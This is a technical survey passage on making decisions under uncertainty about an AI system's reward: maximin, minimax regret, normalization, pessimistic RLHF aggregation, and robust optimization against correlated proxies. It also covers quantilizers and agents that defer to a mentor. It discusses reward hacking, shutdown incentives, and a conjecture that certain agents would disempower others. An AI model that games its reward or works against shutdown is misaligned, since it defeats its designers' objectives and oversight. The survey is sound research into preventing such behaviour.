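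*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) reaches a similar compromise by transforming the values before adding them. One of its formulas replaces a gain of x with ln(x + 1) and a loss of x with 1 − eˣ. A gain of 100 then counts as 4.6 and a loss of 3 as −19, so it takes gains of 100 under five hypotheses to outweigh a loss of 3 under one. Entropic pessimism, which gives low scores exponentially more weight, is a related method.

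Under the last rule, unanimity, the system acts only if no member scores the action below some default, such as doing nothing or asking a person. This rule doesn't require comparing members' scores with each other, but the system may rarely depart from the default, and the choice of default strongly affects the outcome. In the example, the system stays with whichever option is the default, because B is worse than A under R2 and A is worse than B under R1.

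Multiplying R1's values by 1,000 changes what most of the rules pick, even though R1's ranking of the actions, and of gambles between them, stays the same.

| Rule | Original choice | Choice after multiplying R1 by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | A (50 against 1.5) | B (501 against 50) |
| Maximin | B (1 against 0) | B (2 against 0) |
| Minimax regret | A (regret of 1 against 98) | B (regret of 98 against 1,000) |
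| Worst-tail average, α = 0.6 | A (16.7 against 1.2) | B (168 against 16.7) |
| Unanimity | the default | the default |

Maximin looks stable only because the table leaves out randomized policies. If the system may randomize, the maximin policy changes from always choosing B to choosing A 91% of the time. Unlike the average and minimax regret, maximin also depends on where the zero point of each hypothesis is set. Adding 200 to both of R1's original values makes maximin choose A.

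### What the axioms rule out

Each rule is defensible, so mathematicians have tried to choose between them by listing properties that any good rule should have. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an early example, and *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) extends Milnor's results. The "states of nature" in these papers correspond to reward hypotheses here.

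Maximin and minimax regret share six properties. Both rank all the actions without cycles, ignore how the hypotheses are labeled, prefer an action that is better under every hypothesis, and don't reverse a strict preference when values change by a tiny amount. Neither penalizes randomizing between two equally good actions or changes its choice when someone lists a hypothesis twice. Puppe and Schlag prove that two further properties single out each rule, and these properties show what the designers give up by choosing it.

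Maximin violates full independence, the requirement that a risk outside the system's control should not affect its choice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone else's decision will take effect instead, with a result worth 200 under R1 and 0 under R2. A is now worth 100 under R1 and 50 under R2, and B is worth 100.5 under R1 and 1 under R2. Maximin switches from B to A, although the system's own options haven't changed. Minimax regret picks A in both cases.

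What minimax regret gives up is independence from options that nobody chooses. Take new actions, without randomization:

| Action | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 9 | – | 6 |

With only A and B on offer, the rule picks A. Adding C raises the best possible value under R2 from 5 to 9, so the rule now picks B. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explain the objection: a new option may become the choice, but it shouldn't make the system switch between two old ones. (If randomization is allowed, tossing a fair coin between A and C earns 3 and 6, which is at least as good as B under both hypotheses.)

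Savage answered this objection for groups of people. According to Giocoli, he saw minimax regret as a compromise that departs as little as possible from anyone's opinion, and a new option can reasonably change a compromise if some members of the group want it. This defense works when committee members represent people with a claim to be heard. It is less convincing when they are guesses about one unknown objective, because adding C gives the designers no evidence about which guess is right. A chatbot could also produce any text, so the designers' choice of which responses to count as options can affect the hedge.

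Equal-weight averaging avoids that problem but depends on how the designers count hypotheses. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example in which one option is worth 8 and 2 under two hypotheses and another is worth 1 and 7. The first option wins by an average of 5 to 4, but if the second hypothesis is counted twice, the second option wins by 5 to 4. A committee of retrained reward models is prone to this error because near-copies of one model would each get a vote. Splitting one weight among the copies would fix this, but the designers would then have to justify the weights.

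Gustafsson also proves that no rule without weights can have all the properties one would want. Two options worth (2, 1) and (1, 2) under two hypotheses are equally good by symmetry, and they should remain so if we list the second hypothesis twice, giving (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2). A third option worth (2, 2, 1) differs from (1, 2, 2) only by a swap of two hypotheses, so those two are also equally good. That makes (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) equally good, although the first is better under one hypothesis and worse under none. Maximin ranks these two options as equal.

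### Putting hypotheses on one scale

The axioms assume that a 5 under one hypothesis means the same as a 5 under another. Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret also relies on comparisons across hypotheses, even though it uses only differences within each one. In the first example, every value under R2 is higher than every value under R1, so maximin without randomization depends on R1 alone. If no other values are possible, the axioms behind maximin also permit a rule that depends on R2 alone.

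Scores learned with the Bradley–Terry model have a unit, but it measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. If annotators nearly always agree about spelling but often disagree about medical risk, spelling mistakes will produce larger differences in score.

Normalization puts the hypotheses on a common scale by making some statistic equal for all of them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several candidates, including the range from the worst option to the best, the gap between the best option and the mean, and the variance. It tentatively favours variance as the best way to give every theory equal influence. The choice of statistic matters. Suppose R1 separates one excellent response from 99 equally poor ones, while R2 divides the same 100 responses into a good half and a bad half. Equalizing the ranges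 makes the gap between good and bad responses the same size under both hypotheses, whereas equalizing the variances makes the gap about five times as large under R1 as under R2.

The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* defends the simpler range method because adding copies of an existing option changes the variance but not the range. This sensitivity is awkward for a chatbot, since each answer can be worded in many ways. One remedy is to compute the variance over responses sampled from the reference policy, so that each wording counts only as often as that policy uses it.

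If we normalize R1 and R2 using only A and B, all of these methods produce a tie at equal weights because the 98-fold difference in stakes disappears. *Statistical normalization methods* therefore recommends fixing the scale across all the decisions that might arise. If typical decisions involve gaps of about 50 points under both hypotheses, the choice between A and B matters little under R1, and A wins.

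Normalizing each decision separately can also make choices cyclic. Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. When only two options are available, normalization gives each hypothesis one vote, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Even a scale fixed across decisions may not be enough. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory being considered.

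Designers could instead use something that has value under every hypothesis as the unit. A participant in the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested setting the value of one dollar equal for all theories, then found a flaw. If a theory has diminishing returns, spending less on it makes its next dollar more valuable, so its weight must fall to keep the dollar's value equal. The lower weight leads to even less spending, until the theory gets nothing.

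### Zero at the status quo

One proposal for limiting an AI system's impact fixes each reward hypothesis's zero instead of its unit. It shifts every hypothesis so that the status quo, meaning what the designers expect if the system shuts down at once, is worth 0. The system then applies maximin. Since shutting down scores 0 under every hypothesis, the policy that maximin picks must do at least as well as shutdown, on average, under every hypothesis. In effect, the proposal requires unanimity and uses maximin to choose among the policies that pass.

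The units still matter, because the system will spend most of its effort on a hypothesis whose value is hard to raise above zero. If the committee contains both a reward function and its exact negative, the system may only be able to shut down. Smith and colleagues expect a similar result from strict maximin with dozens of objectives, since almost any action will score below zero on at least one of them.

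The proposal includes an example that combines hedging with learning. Action X is worth 5 under hypothesis H1 and 0 under H2, action Y is worth 0 under H1 and 5 under H2, and a compromise Z is worth 3 under both. Without further evidence, a system using maximin chooses Z. The choice changes if the system receives a signal before it acts, and the signal is right 75% of the time whichever hypothesis is true. Choosing X when the signal indicates H1 and Y when it indicates H2 has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either hypothesis, so the system does better by maximin if it acts on the signal. The same holds for any accuracy above 60%. The calculation uses the probability of each signal under each hypothesis, but no prior probability for the hypotheses.

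This works only if the system commits to its plan before the signal arrives. Suppose the signal has pointed to H1. H2 is still possible, and X is worth 0 if H2 is true, so a system that applied maximin again would go back to Z. But a plan made in ignorance can accept a loss in the actual situation in exchange for gains in situations that the designers already know are not real. To prevent this, the system has to start with everything the designers know, but then it cannot use that evidence to learn about the hypotheses. The proposal does not resolve this conflict.

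*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) offers a way to keep learning. It gives each probability distribution a weight, lowers the weight of those that predicted the evidence badly, and multiplies regrets by the weights. After a signal for H1, H2 has a third of H1's weight. The largest weighted regret is then 5/3 for X, 2 for Z and 5 for Y, so X is the best of the three actions.

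A variant of the status-quo proposal lets the system do more by adding ε times the designers' favourite objective to the worst-case value. If ε is 0.01 and the favourite objective can rise by at most 100 above the status quo, the value under any hypothesis can't fall below −1 on average. But the variant doesn't guarantee that the system will stop when told to. If the system's earlier actions pushed the value under some hypothesis below zero, repairing the damage may score better than shutting down.

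### Objectives that resist comparison

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that in some cases no correct exchange rate exists, and that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not rank every pair of outcomes. The argument starts from impossibility theorems about the ethics of population size, which show that several plausible principles, taken together, rank a series of imaginary populations in a circle. Normalizing doesn't help much, because an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing that seems sensible for today's population would make the average almost irrelevant if the population grew enormously.

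A ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked avoids the contradiction. A unanimity rule produces such a ranking because it leaves two outcomes unranked whenever the members disagree about them. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must stay undecided, because if only one did, the others would form a chain that decides it.

The alternative is to assign probabilities to complete rankings, which amounts to a weighted committee. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n principles in the circle, so the principles' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a chance of 1/n or more of being violated, which is one in three when there are three principles.

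Eckersley suggests that such a system could take the option most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. This rule needs no common scale, but it ignores the stakes. With a 60% weight on R1 in the first example and a required margin of 10 percentage points, the system would pick B, which gains 1 if R1 is true and loses 98 if R2 is.

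Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The paper proves neither conjecture. The second looks doubtful when nearly every hypothesis rewards control over more resources, because the uncertainty then gives the agent no reason to hold back.

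### The Bayesian objection

Many decision theorists would reject every rule here except the weighted average. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* states their argument that once the designers have expressed their uncertainty as a probability distribution over utility functions, the best they can do is maximize expected value. The classic support is Savage's 1954 book, which proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility for some set of personal probabilities. Giocoli reports that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

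Wald's complete class theorem of 1947 strengthens the objection. Under fairly general conditions, for every decision rule that uses no prior, some rule based on a prior does at least as well whatever the truth is. Avoiding priors therefore has no advantage in itself. A minimax-regret policy is already optimal under the least favorable prior, and a Bayesian will ask why the designers should act on that prior instead of the one they believe.

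In the signal example, if the designers start out 90% sure of H1, they are still 75% sure of it after a signal for H2. The best policy by expected value is therefore to ignore the signal and always choose X, which yields 4.5 on average. Acting on the signal, as maximin recommends, yields 3.75, or 0.75 less. But always choosing X yields nothing if H2 is true.

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* responds to the objection by questioning whether the true utility function is drawn from the distribution that the designers wrote down. The average of 4.5 depends on H1 having a probability of 90%. If H1 deserves a probability of 60%, always choosing X earns 3 on average, while acting on the signal still earns 3.75. Ignoring the signal is better only if the probability of H1 is above 75%.

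Many people seem to treat probabilities they don't trust differently from known odds. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) describes Daniel Ellsberg's example of two urns of red and black balls, one with equal numbers of each colour and the other with an unknown mix. People tend to prefer betting on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, because if red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, black must have a probability above one half. A Bayesian can call this preference a common mistake, but the textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* points out that theorists after Ellsberg built coherent systems of axioms that allow it. The charge of irrationality therefore depends on accepting Savage's axioms.

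For a committee of reward models, it matters in practice whether the designers have evidence for the weights they give each model. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is poor evidence because it barely differs between retrained reward models.

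## Pessimistic optimization against the worst plausible reward

Designers who can't justify weights for their reward hypotheses can use pessimism, which means optimizing a policy against the worst hypothesis. Like minimax regret, pessimism starts from a set of plausible rewards, but it usually compares a policy with a baseline the designers already have, such as the reference policy, rather than with the best policy for each reward.

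Suppose a chatbot's usual answer is worth 5 under both R1 and R2, and a new style of answer is worth 4 under R1 and 15 under R2.

| Policy | Gain over the usual answer under R1 | Gain under R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| New style | −1 | 10 | 1 |

A pessimist keeps the usual answer, because any use of the new style loses something if R1 is true. Minimax regret picks the new style or, if the policy may randomize, uses it ten times out of eleven. The pessimist passes up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This makes sense only if falling below the baseline would be much worse than a loss of 1, or if the designers doubt the figure of 15.

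A policy's gain over a baseline, like its regret, doesn't depend on each reward model's arbitrary zero point, so it makes sense to take the lowest gain across the models.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Developers with several reward models usually combine the scores for each response into one number and train the policy on that. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, discuss three common rules:

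- the mean of the scores,
- the minimum,
- the mean minus k times the variance, where the developers choose k.

They derive all three from one formula. Imagine an opponent who wants the response to look bad and can shift weight between committee members. The members start with weights p, which are equal here. The opponent picks new weights Q but pays β·KL(Q‖p) for moving away from p. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

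min over Q of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p).

To find it, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let Q\* be the weights p·exp(−r/β)/C. Taking logarithms gives r = −β·log(Q\*/p) − β·log C. Substituting this for r turns the total into β·KL(Q‖Q\*) − β·log C. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the opponent picks Q\* and the score is

−β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty for shifting weight keeps the weights from moving, and the score is the mean. As β approaches 0, the penalty disappears, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring member, and the score is the minimum. For values in between, a series expansion gives the mean, minus the variance divided by 2β, plus terms that depend on the shape of the distribution. Those terms are zero if the scores follow a normal distribution, and the formula is then exactly the variance rule with k = 1/(2β).

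Take a committee of ten in which eight members score a response 2 and two members score it −2. The variance is 2.56.

| Rule | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Formula | 1.06 | −0.46 | −1.60 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 1.07 | −0.08 | −3.92 |
| Minimum | −2 | −2 | −2 |

At β = 1, the opponent gives the two dissenters 93% of the weight. At β = 0.25, it gives them nearly all the weight, and the score is −2 plus the opponent's 0.40 penalty for shifting the weight.

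At β = 1 the variance rule is too lenient here, because it ignores that the unusual scores are all low. At β = 0.25 it is too harsh, giving −3.92, which is lower than any member's score and so lower than any reweighting of the committee could produce. The rule can also give a response a lower value when a member raises its score. If two members both score a response 0, the rule gives 0. If one of them raises its score to 10, the mean is 5 and the variance 25, so with k = 1 the rule gives −20.

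Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small committees. Five members are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution (even the variance has a typical error of about 71%), and with a small β the exact formula can depend almost entirely on a single low score. They also suggest setting β equal to λ, the weight of the KL penalty in training, so that there is one less parameter to tune. This is only a convenience, because the two parameters do different things: β sets how much to distrust the reward models, and λ controls how far the policy may move. Their paper is a derivation and doesn't test the suggestion.

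The same paper derives an optimistic counterpart, β·log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian account of reinforcement learning. With this formula, the example response scores 1.78 at β = 1, so disagreement raises the score above the mean. Someone maximizing expected reward would use the mean, so pessimism is an extra choice that designers have to justify by the harm an overrated response can do.

All three rules work on one response at a time, which matters for the minimum. Suppose two committee members score response X at 3 and 0, response Y at 0 and 3, and a safe response at 1 each. X and Y both have a minimum of 0, so a policy trained on minimums gives the safe response. But a policy that alternates between X and Y averages 1.5 under either member. Taking the minimum for each response lets the worst-case member change from one response to the next, although only one reward function can be true.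 Maximin over whole policies doesn't allow this. The minimum rule is therefore more cautious than the worst case over the committee requires, and it misses hedges that work by mixing responses. Eisenstein and colleagues report that training on the minimum sometimes does worse than training on the mean.

None of these rules corrects an error that all the members share.

### Pessimism over a confidence set

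A handful of retrained reward models is a rough sample of the reward functions consistent with the data. A more systematic approach, from statistical theory, is to consider every reward function that explains the recorded comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the earlier bound on covers for linear rewards, takes this approach.

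Let G(π, r) = V(π, r) − V(π_ref, r) be a policy's gain over the reference policy under reward r. The pessimistic policy π̂ is the one whose lowest gain over the set is highest. If the true reward r\* is in the set, two guarantees follow. First, π̂ is at least as good as the reference policy, whose gain is always 0. Second, for any other policy π,

G(π̂, r\*) ≥ min over r of G(π̂, r) ≥ min over r of G(π, r),

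so π̂ falls short of π by at most G(π, r\*) − min over r of G(π, r). This is the gap between what π really gains and the least it might gain given the data. If the comparisons include plenty of responses like those of the best policy, the gap is small and pessimism costs little. If they include few, the best policy may be out of reach.

Suppose response A beat the reference response in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and response B beat it in 4 of 5. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry gains are 0.41 for A and 1.39 for B. The usual 95% confidence set allows gains from 0.28 to 0.53 for A, but from −0.52 to 4.36 for B. Standard training would favour B because its best-fitting gain is higher. Minimax regret also favours B if the policy has to commit to one response, because choosing A could forgo a gain of up to 4.08, while choosing B could forgo at most 1.05. A pessimist picks A because its lowest plausible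 gain is higher. Minimax regret tends to favour poorly tested options because they might be excellent, whereas pessimism tends to avoid them because they might be bad.

*Sail into the Headwind* describes how chance in a finite data set can mislead training by making poor responses look good or decent responses look bad, and proves that many preference-learning methods suffer from both problems. A confidence set protects only against poor responses that look good. If a decent response loses a few comparisons by bad luck, a pessimistic policy will avoid it until someone collects more comparisons.

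A confidence set can be represented without a finite committee. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the data confine the weights to an ellipsoid around the best estimate, the worst-case gain of a response equals its estimated gain minus a multiple of its distance from the reference responses, measured relative to how much the data vary in each direction. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a penalty of this kind that needs only one reward model. They trained the reward model to keep only the information that helps predict preferences, and examined its internal features for four language models and 15 data sets. Responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the language model's responses before reinforcement learning, while ordinary responses stayed close. They penalize that distance during training and report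 that this is equivalent to pessimism over the reward model's internal features.

### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

Designers can also assume a minimum quality for the reward they have, instead of deriving the plausible set from comparisons. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, 2024) calls a proxy reward correlated if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two may differ without limit elsewhere. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with a policy that gets less true reward than the reference policy.

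Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against all rewards with a given ρ at once. The set is infinite, but its worst member has a simple formula. Shift and scale the proxy P so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, and do the same with the true reward R. Then

R = ρ·P + √(1 − ρ²)·U,

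where U is some unknown function with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with P. Each possible U gives one reward in the set.

Now let w be the ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the reference policy does. The new policy's value is the average of w·R under the reference policy. Three quantities determine the worst case: ρ, the policy's average proxy reward g, and the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy. The ratio w splits into 1, a part g·P that follows the proxy, and a remainder with a mean square of χ² − g². The worst U is as high as possible where the remainder is low and the reverse, so the worst-case value is

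ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

The reference policy scores 0 on this scale, so the formula is also a lower bound on the true improvement over it, in standard deviations of the true reward. The bound holds only if the new policy never takes an action that the reference policy never takes. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward of such actions, so it could be arbitrarily low.

Suppose the reference policy picks one of four responses at random, and the proxy scores two of them 1 and two of them −1. Let ρ = 0.8. A policy that always gives the same high-scoring response has g = 1 and χ² = 3, so its worst case is 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05. A policy that gives each of the two high-scoring responses half the time has g = 1 and χ² = 1, so the remainder is zero and the guaranteed improvement is 0.8. Committing to one of two responses that the proxy scores equally lowers the worst case,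 so optimizing the worst case hedges between them without requiring a list of reward hypotheses.

*Correlated Proxies* proposes occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), which maximizes the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². ORPO therefore penalizes all movement away from the reference policy, including movement in proportion to the proxy, which the worst-case formula does not penalize.

#### Results in five environments

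Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in five simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy and a true reward that the policies never saw in training:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards speed where the true reward uses commuting time.
- In pandemic response, the proxy leaves out political cost.
- In blood glucose control, the proxy is the patient's expected cost and the true reward is a measure of health risk.
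- In a tomato-watering game, the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In language-model training, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward.

The worst-case columns use the normalized scale on which the reference policy scores 0.

| Task | ρ used in training | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
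|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min had the better worst case in every task, as expected, since it optimizes the worst case. On true reward, ORPO did better in three tasks and max-min in two. The pandemic task is the best argument for max-min. ORPO raised the proxy there but pushed the true reward below the reference policy's, while max-min improved both. The comparison is somewhat biased toward ORPO, because its developers chose its settings using the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose ρ by the worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

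Every worst-case value in the table is negative, whereas copying the reference policy would have scored 0. The trained policies are therefore far from the optimum of the max-min problem in some tasks, and the lower bound doesn't certify an improvement in any task. The true reward improved in all five tasks, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

One likely source of trouble is the ratio w, which is hard to calculate in a large task. Liu and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. When they gave ORPO an equally well-trained classifier, its worst case in the glucose task improved from −27.5 to −8.8, and in the tomato task it reached −1.09, better than max-min. (The tomato figures leave out actions that the reference policy never took. Max-min took such actions about 1 time in 100,000, compared with 3 times for the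 improved ORPO and 25 for the original.)

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights, which makes the plausible set much smaller. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the resulting policies had worst cases of 0.20 and 0.65 over all such rewards built from the proxy's features. These values would certify a real improvement if the true reward were realizable, meaning that it could be built from those features. But in both tasks the true reward includes a feature that the proxy lacks, and with the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The policies still did well on the actual true reward, scoring −675 in the traffic task and −9.9 in the pandemic task, where −9.9 was the best result of any method.

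The linear version also shows which features the worst-case reward emphasizes. In the pandemic task, the weight on political cost was large for ORPO's policy and zero for the max-min policy, because the max-min policy's average on that feature was exactly zero. A designer could use these weights to see where the proxy needs fixing.

#### Comparison with an ensemble

In the language-model task, Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on an ensemble of reward models, following Eisenstein and colleagues. The ensemble policy reached the highest proxy reward, −0.17, compared with −0.21 for max-min and −0.29 for the reference policy. But its true reward was 16.12, a gain of 0.15 over the reference policy, compared with gains of 0.35 for max-min and 0.54 for ORPO. They also report a lower worst-case reward for the ensemble policy than for max-min.

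They conclude that an ensemble alone isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. The result is consistent with ensemble members sharing errors, but it comes from one ensemble in one task with very small proxy models. The two approaches can also work together. An ensemble's average could serve as the proxy, and it would probably correlate better with the true reward than a single model does.

#### Choosing the correlation

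The max-min method uses a single number, ρ, instead of a committee, but the true value of ρ is unknown. In theory, a low guess is safe. As long as the policy has a positive average proxy reward, a lower ρ only reduces the guaranteed improvement, and the most pessimistic policy should stay close to the reference policy.

Training didn't behave that way. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in four of the tasks.

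| Task | Values of ρ at which max-min beat the reference policy on true reward |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Glucose | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Tomato | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Outside these ranges, the results were often much worse than the reference policy's. In the tomato game, the true reward was 8.24 at ρ = 0.4 and 0.13 at ρ = 0.1, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy. No value worked in both the traffic and the pandemic tasks. The failures at low ρ contradict the theory, under which caution should at worst bring no improvement, and they suggest that training against a very adversarial reward is itself unstable.

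If people can supply true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, designers can use them to estimate ρ as an ordinary correlation. With 100 such labels and a sample correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and a cautious designer would use the lower end. Liu and colleagues also propose, as future work, applying minimax regret to ρ itself. Designers would compare each policy's worst-case performance at each ρ with the best achievable there, then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This would remain pessimistic about the reward for a given ρ without basing the choice solely on the lowest ρ.

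### Quantilizers

The chi-squared penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference policy on average, while quantilizers, proposed by Jessica Taylor, limit how much more likely any single action can become. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, introduces the proposal with the example of a system that maximizes its stock-market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

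Suppose the designers know a base distribution γ over actions, such as the trades that competent people make. Each action may have a hidden cost, which is never negative. They know only that the average cost under γ is at most C. For any policy π, the worst hidden cost then falls entirely on the action whose probability has risen most, and the expected cost can be as high as

C × the largest value of π(a)/γ(a).

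Keeping the expected cost below C/q, for some fraction q, requires that no action become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution γ. Within that limit, the best policy for the stated goal multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by 1/q until the total reaches 1. This policy is a quantilizer, which samples at random from the top fraction q of γ, ranked by the stated goal. It is therefore optimal against an opponent whose only constraint is the average cost under γ.

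If human traders would cause a crash once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000. The limit also applies to successes, so if people would find a brilliant trade once in a million tries, the quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000. Best-of-n sampling has the same kind of limit, with n in place of 1/q.

In tasks with many steps, designers have to apply the limit to whole plans rather than to each step. Over 100 steps, a system that chooses from the top 90% of actions at each step can make a particular sequence up to (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, times as likely as people would, even though it seems to barely optimize at any one step. The guarantee also assumes that the system can safely imitate the base distribution, which may not be true if a million copies act at once.

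*“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* objects that there is no principled way to choose q, or any similar setting for pessimism. In one possible world, the true value might collapse as soon as q falls below some threshold, while in another a much smaller q is harmless and necessary for good results. No single value suits both worlds, and designers don't know which one they are in. The results for ρ in the traffic and pandemic tasks are an example of this problem. The essay also gives the example of an AI that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. Leaving the button alone is cautious if pressing it would launch the weapons, but disastrous if pressing it would cancel a launch.

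### An agent that defers to a mentor

A pessimistic system that avoids everything unfamiliar can't learn whether any of it is good. Cohen and Hutter (2020) address this in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* by letting the agent hand control to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

The agent holds a probability distribution over world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward, between 0 and 1, it will receive. At every step, the agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95%. The selection changes as evidence arrives. The agent then follows the plan with the highest worst-case value across the selected models.

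Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. A new action is worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0 under them, and a familiar action is worth 0.3 under all three. With a share of 90%, the committee consists of the first two models, and the agent picks the new action because its worst case is 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the familiar action. With a share of 96%, the committee also includes the third model, so the new action's worst case falls to 0 and the agent picks the familiar action.

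To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It calculates what the mentor would earn if both models were correct, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive number. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3, and the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent has a 20% chance of deferring. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0. The more the mentor might know that the agent doesn't, the more often the agent defers.

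Cohen and Hutter prove three results:

- In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability of deferring goes to zero.
- With a suitable class of models and a high enough share, the agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before. The event has to belong to a chosen complexity class, but the designers don't have to specify it or even think of it.

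The first two results hold because any model that keeps a substantial probability must eventually agree with the truth about what happens under the agent's own behaviour. The committee's disagreement about familiar situations therefore disappears, but its disagreement about unprecedented events remains. For any such event, a model could match the true world until the event happens and then predict zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can lower this model's probability relative to that of the true model. If the committee includes it, a plan that sets off the event immediately has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent defers to the mentor, who may still cause the event.

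These results apply to an idealized agent. They require that the agent's models of the world include the true one, that its models of the mentor include the mentor's actual policy, and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some positive minimum. In the general setting, no practical computation can update the probabilities. The agent also observes its reward, so its pessimism covers doubt about which rewards will arrive, but not about whether those rewards are the right objective. If the rewards came from a flawed reward model, the agent would learn to expect that model's scores and pursue them cautiously.

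### Is pessimism too cautious?

Cohen and Hutter themselves cite a 2003 study by Chris Gaskett, which found that preparing for the worst possible outcome at every step did more harm than good. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) provides more recent evidence by comparing worst-case value and worst-case regret over the same set of rewards. The set contains every reward whose scores for a prompt differ from the learned scores by at most δ in total.

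Suppose three responses have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. A policy that maximizes worst-case value gives the first two responses 50% probability each. The opponent does the most damage by subtracting 2 points from the most likely response, so splitting the probability evenly limits the loss. Minimizing worst-case regret instead gives the first response 75% probability and the second 25%, which still favors the response with the higher score. This policy can lose at most 0.75 compared with the best response, while always choosing the first could lose 1.

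Wang and colleagues show that, for any number of responses, the regret-based policy follows a "water-filling" rule. Each response other than the best gets a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and the best response gets the remaining probability. A larger δ lowers the threshold, so more responses get some probability. With a very large δ, the policy becomes uniform over all possible responses, which for a language model would mean mostly gibberish. Pessimism relative to a reference policy works better in this extreme because it returns to the reference policy.

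For real language models, the algorithm gives a bonus to responses that score well but that the policy rarely produces. This is nearly the reverse of a variance penalty, because it spreads the policy over several good responses instead of steering it away from uncertain ones. The size of δ grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is less reliable there.

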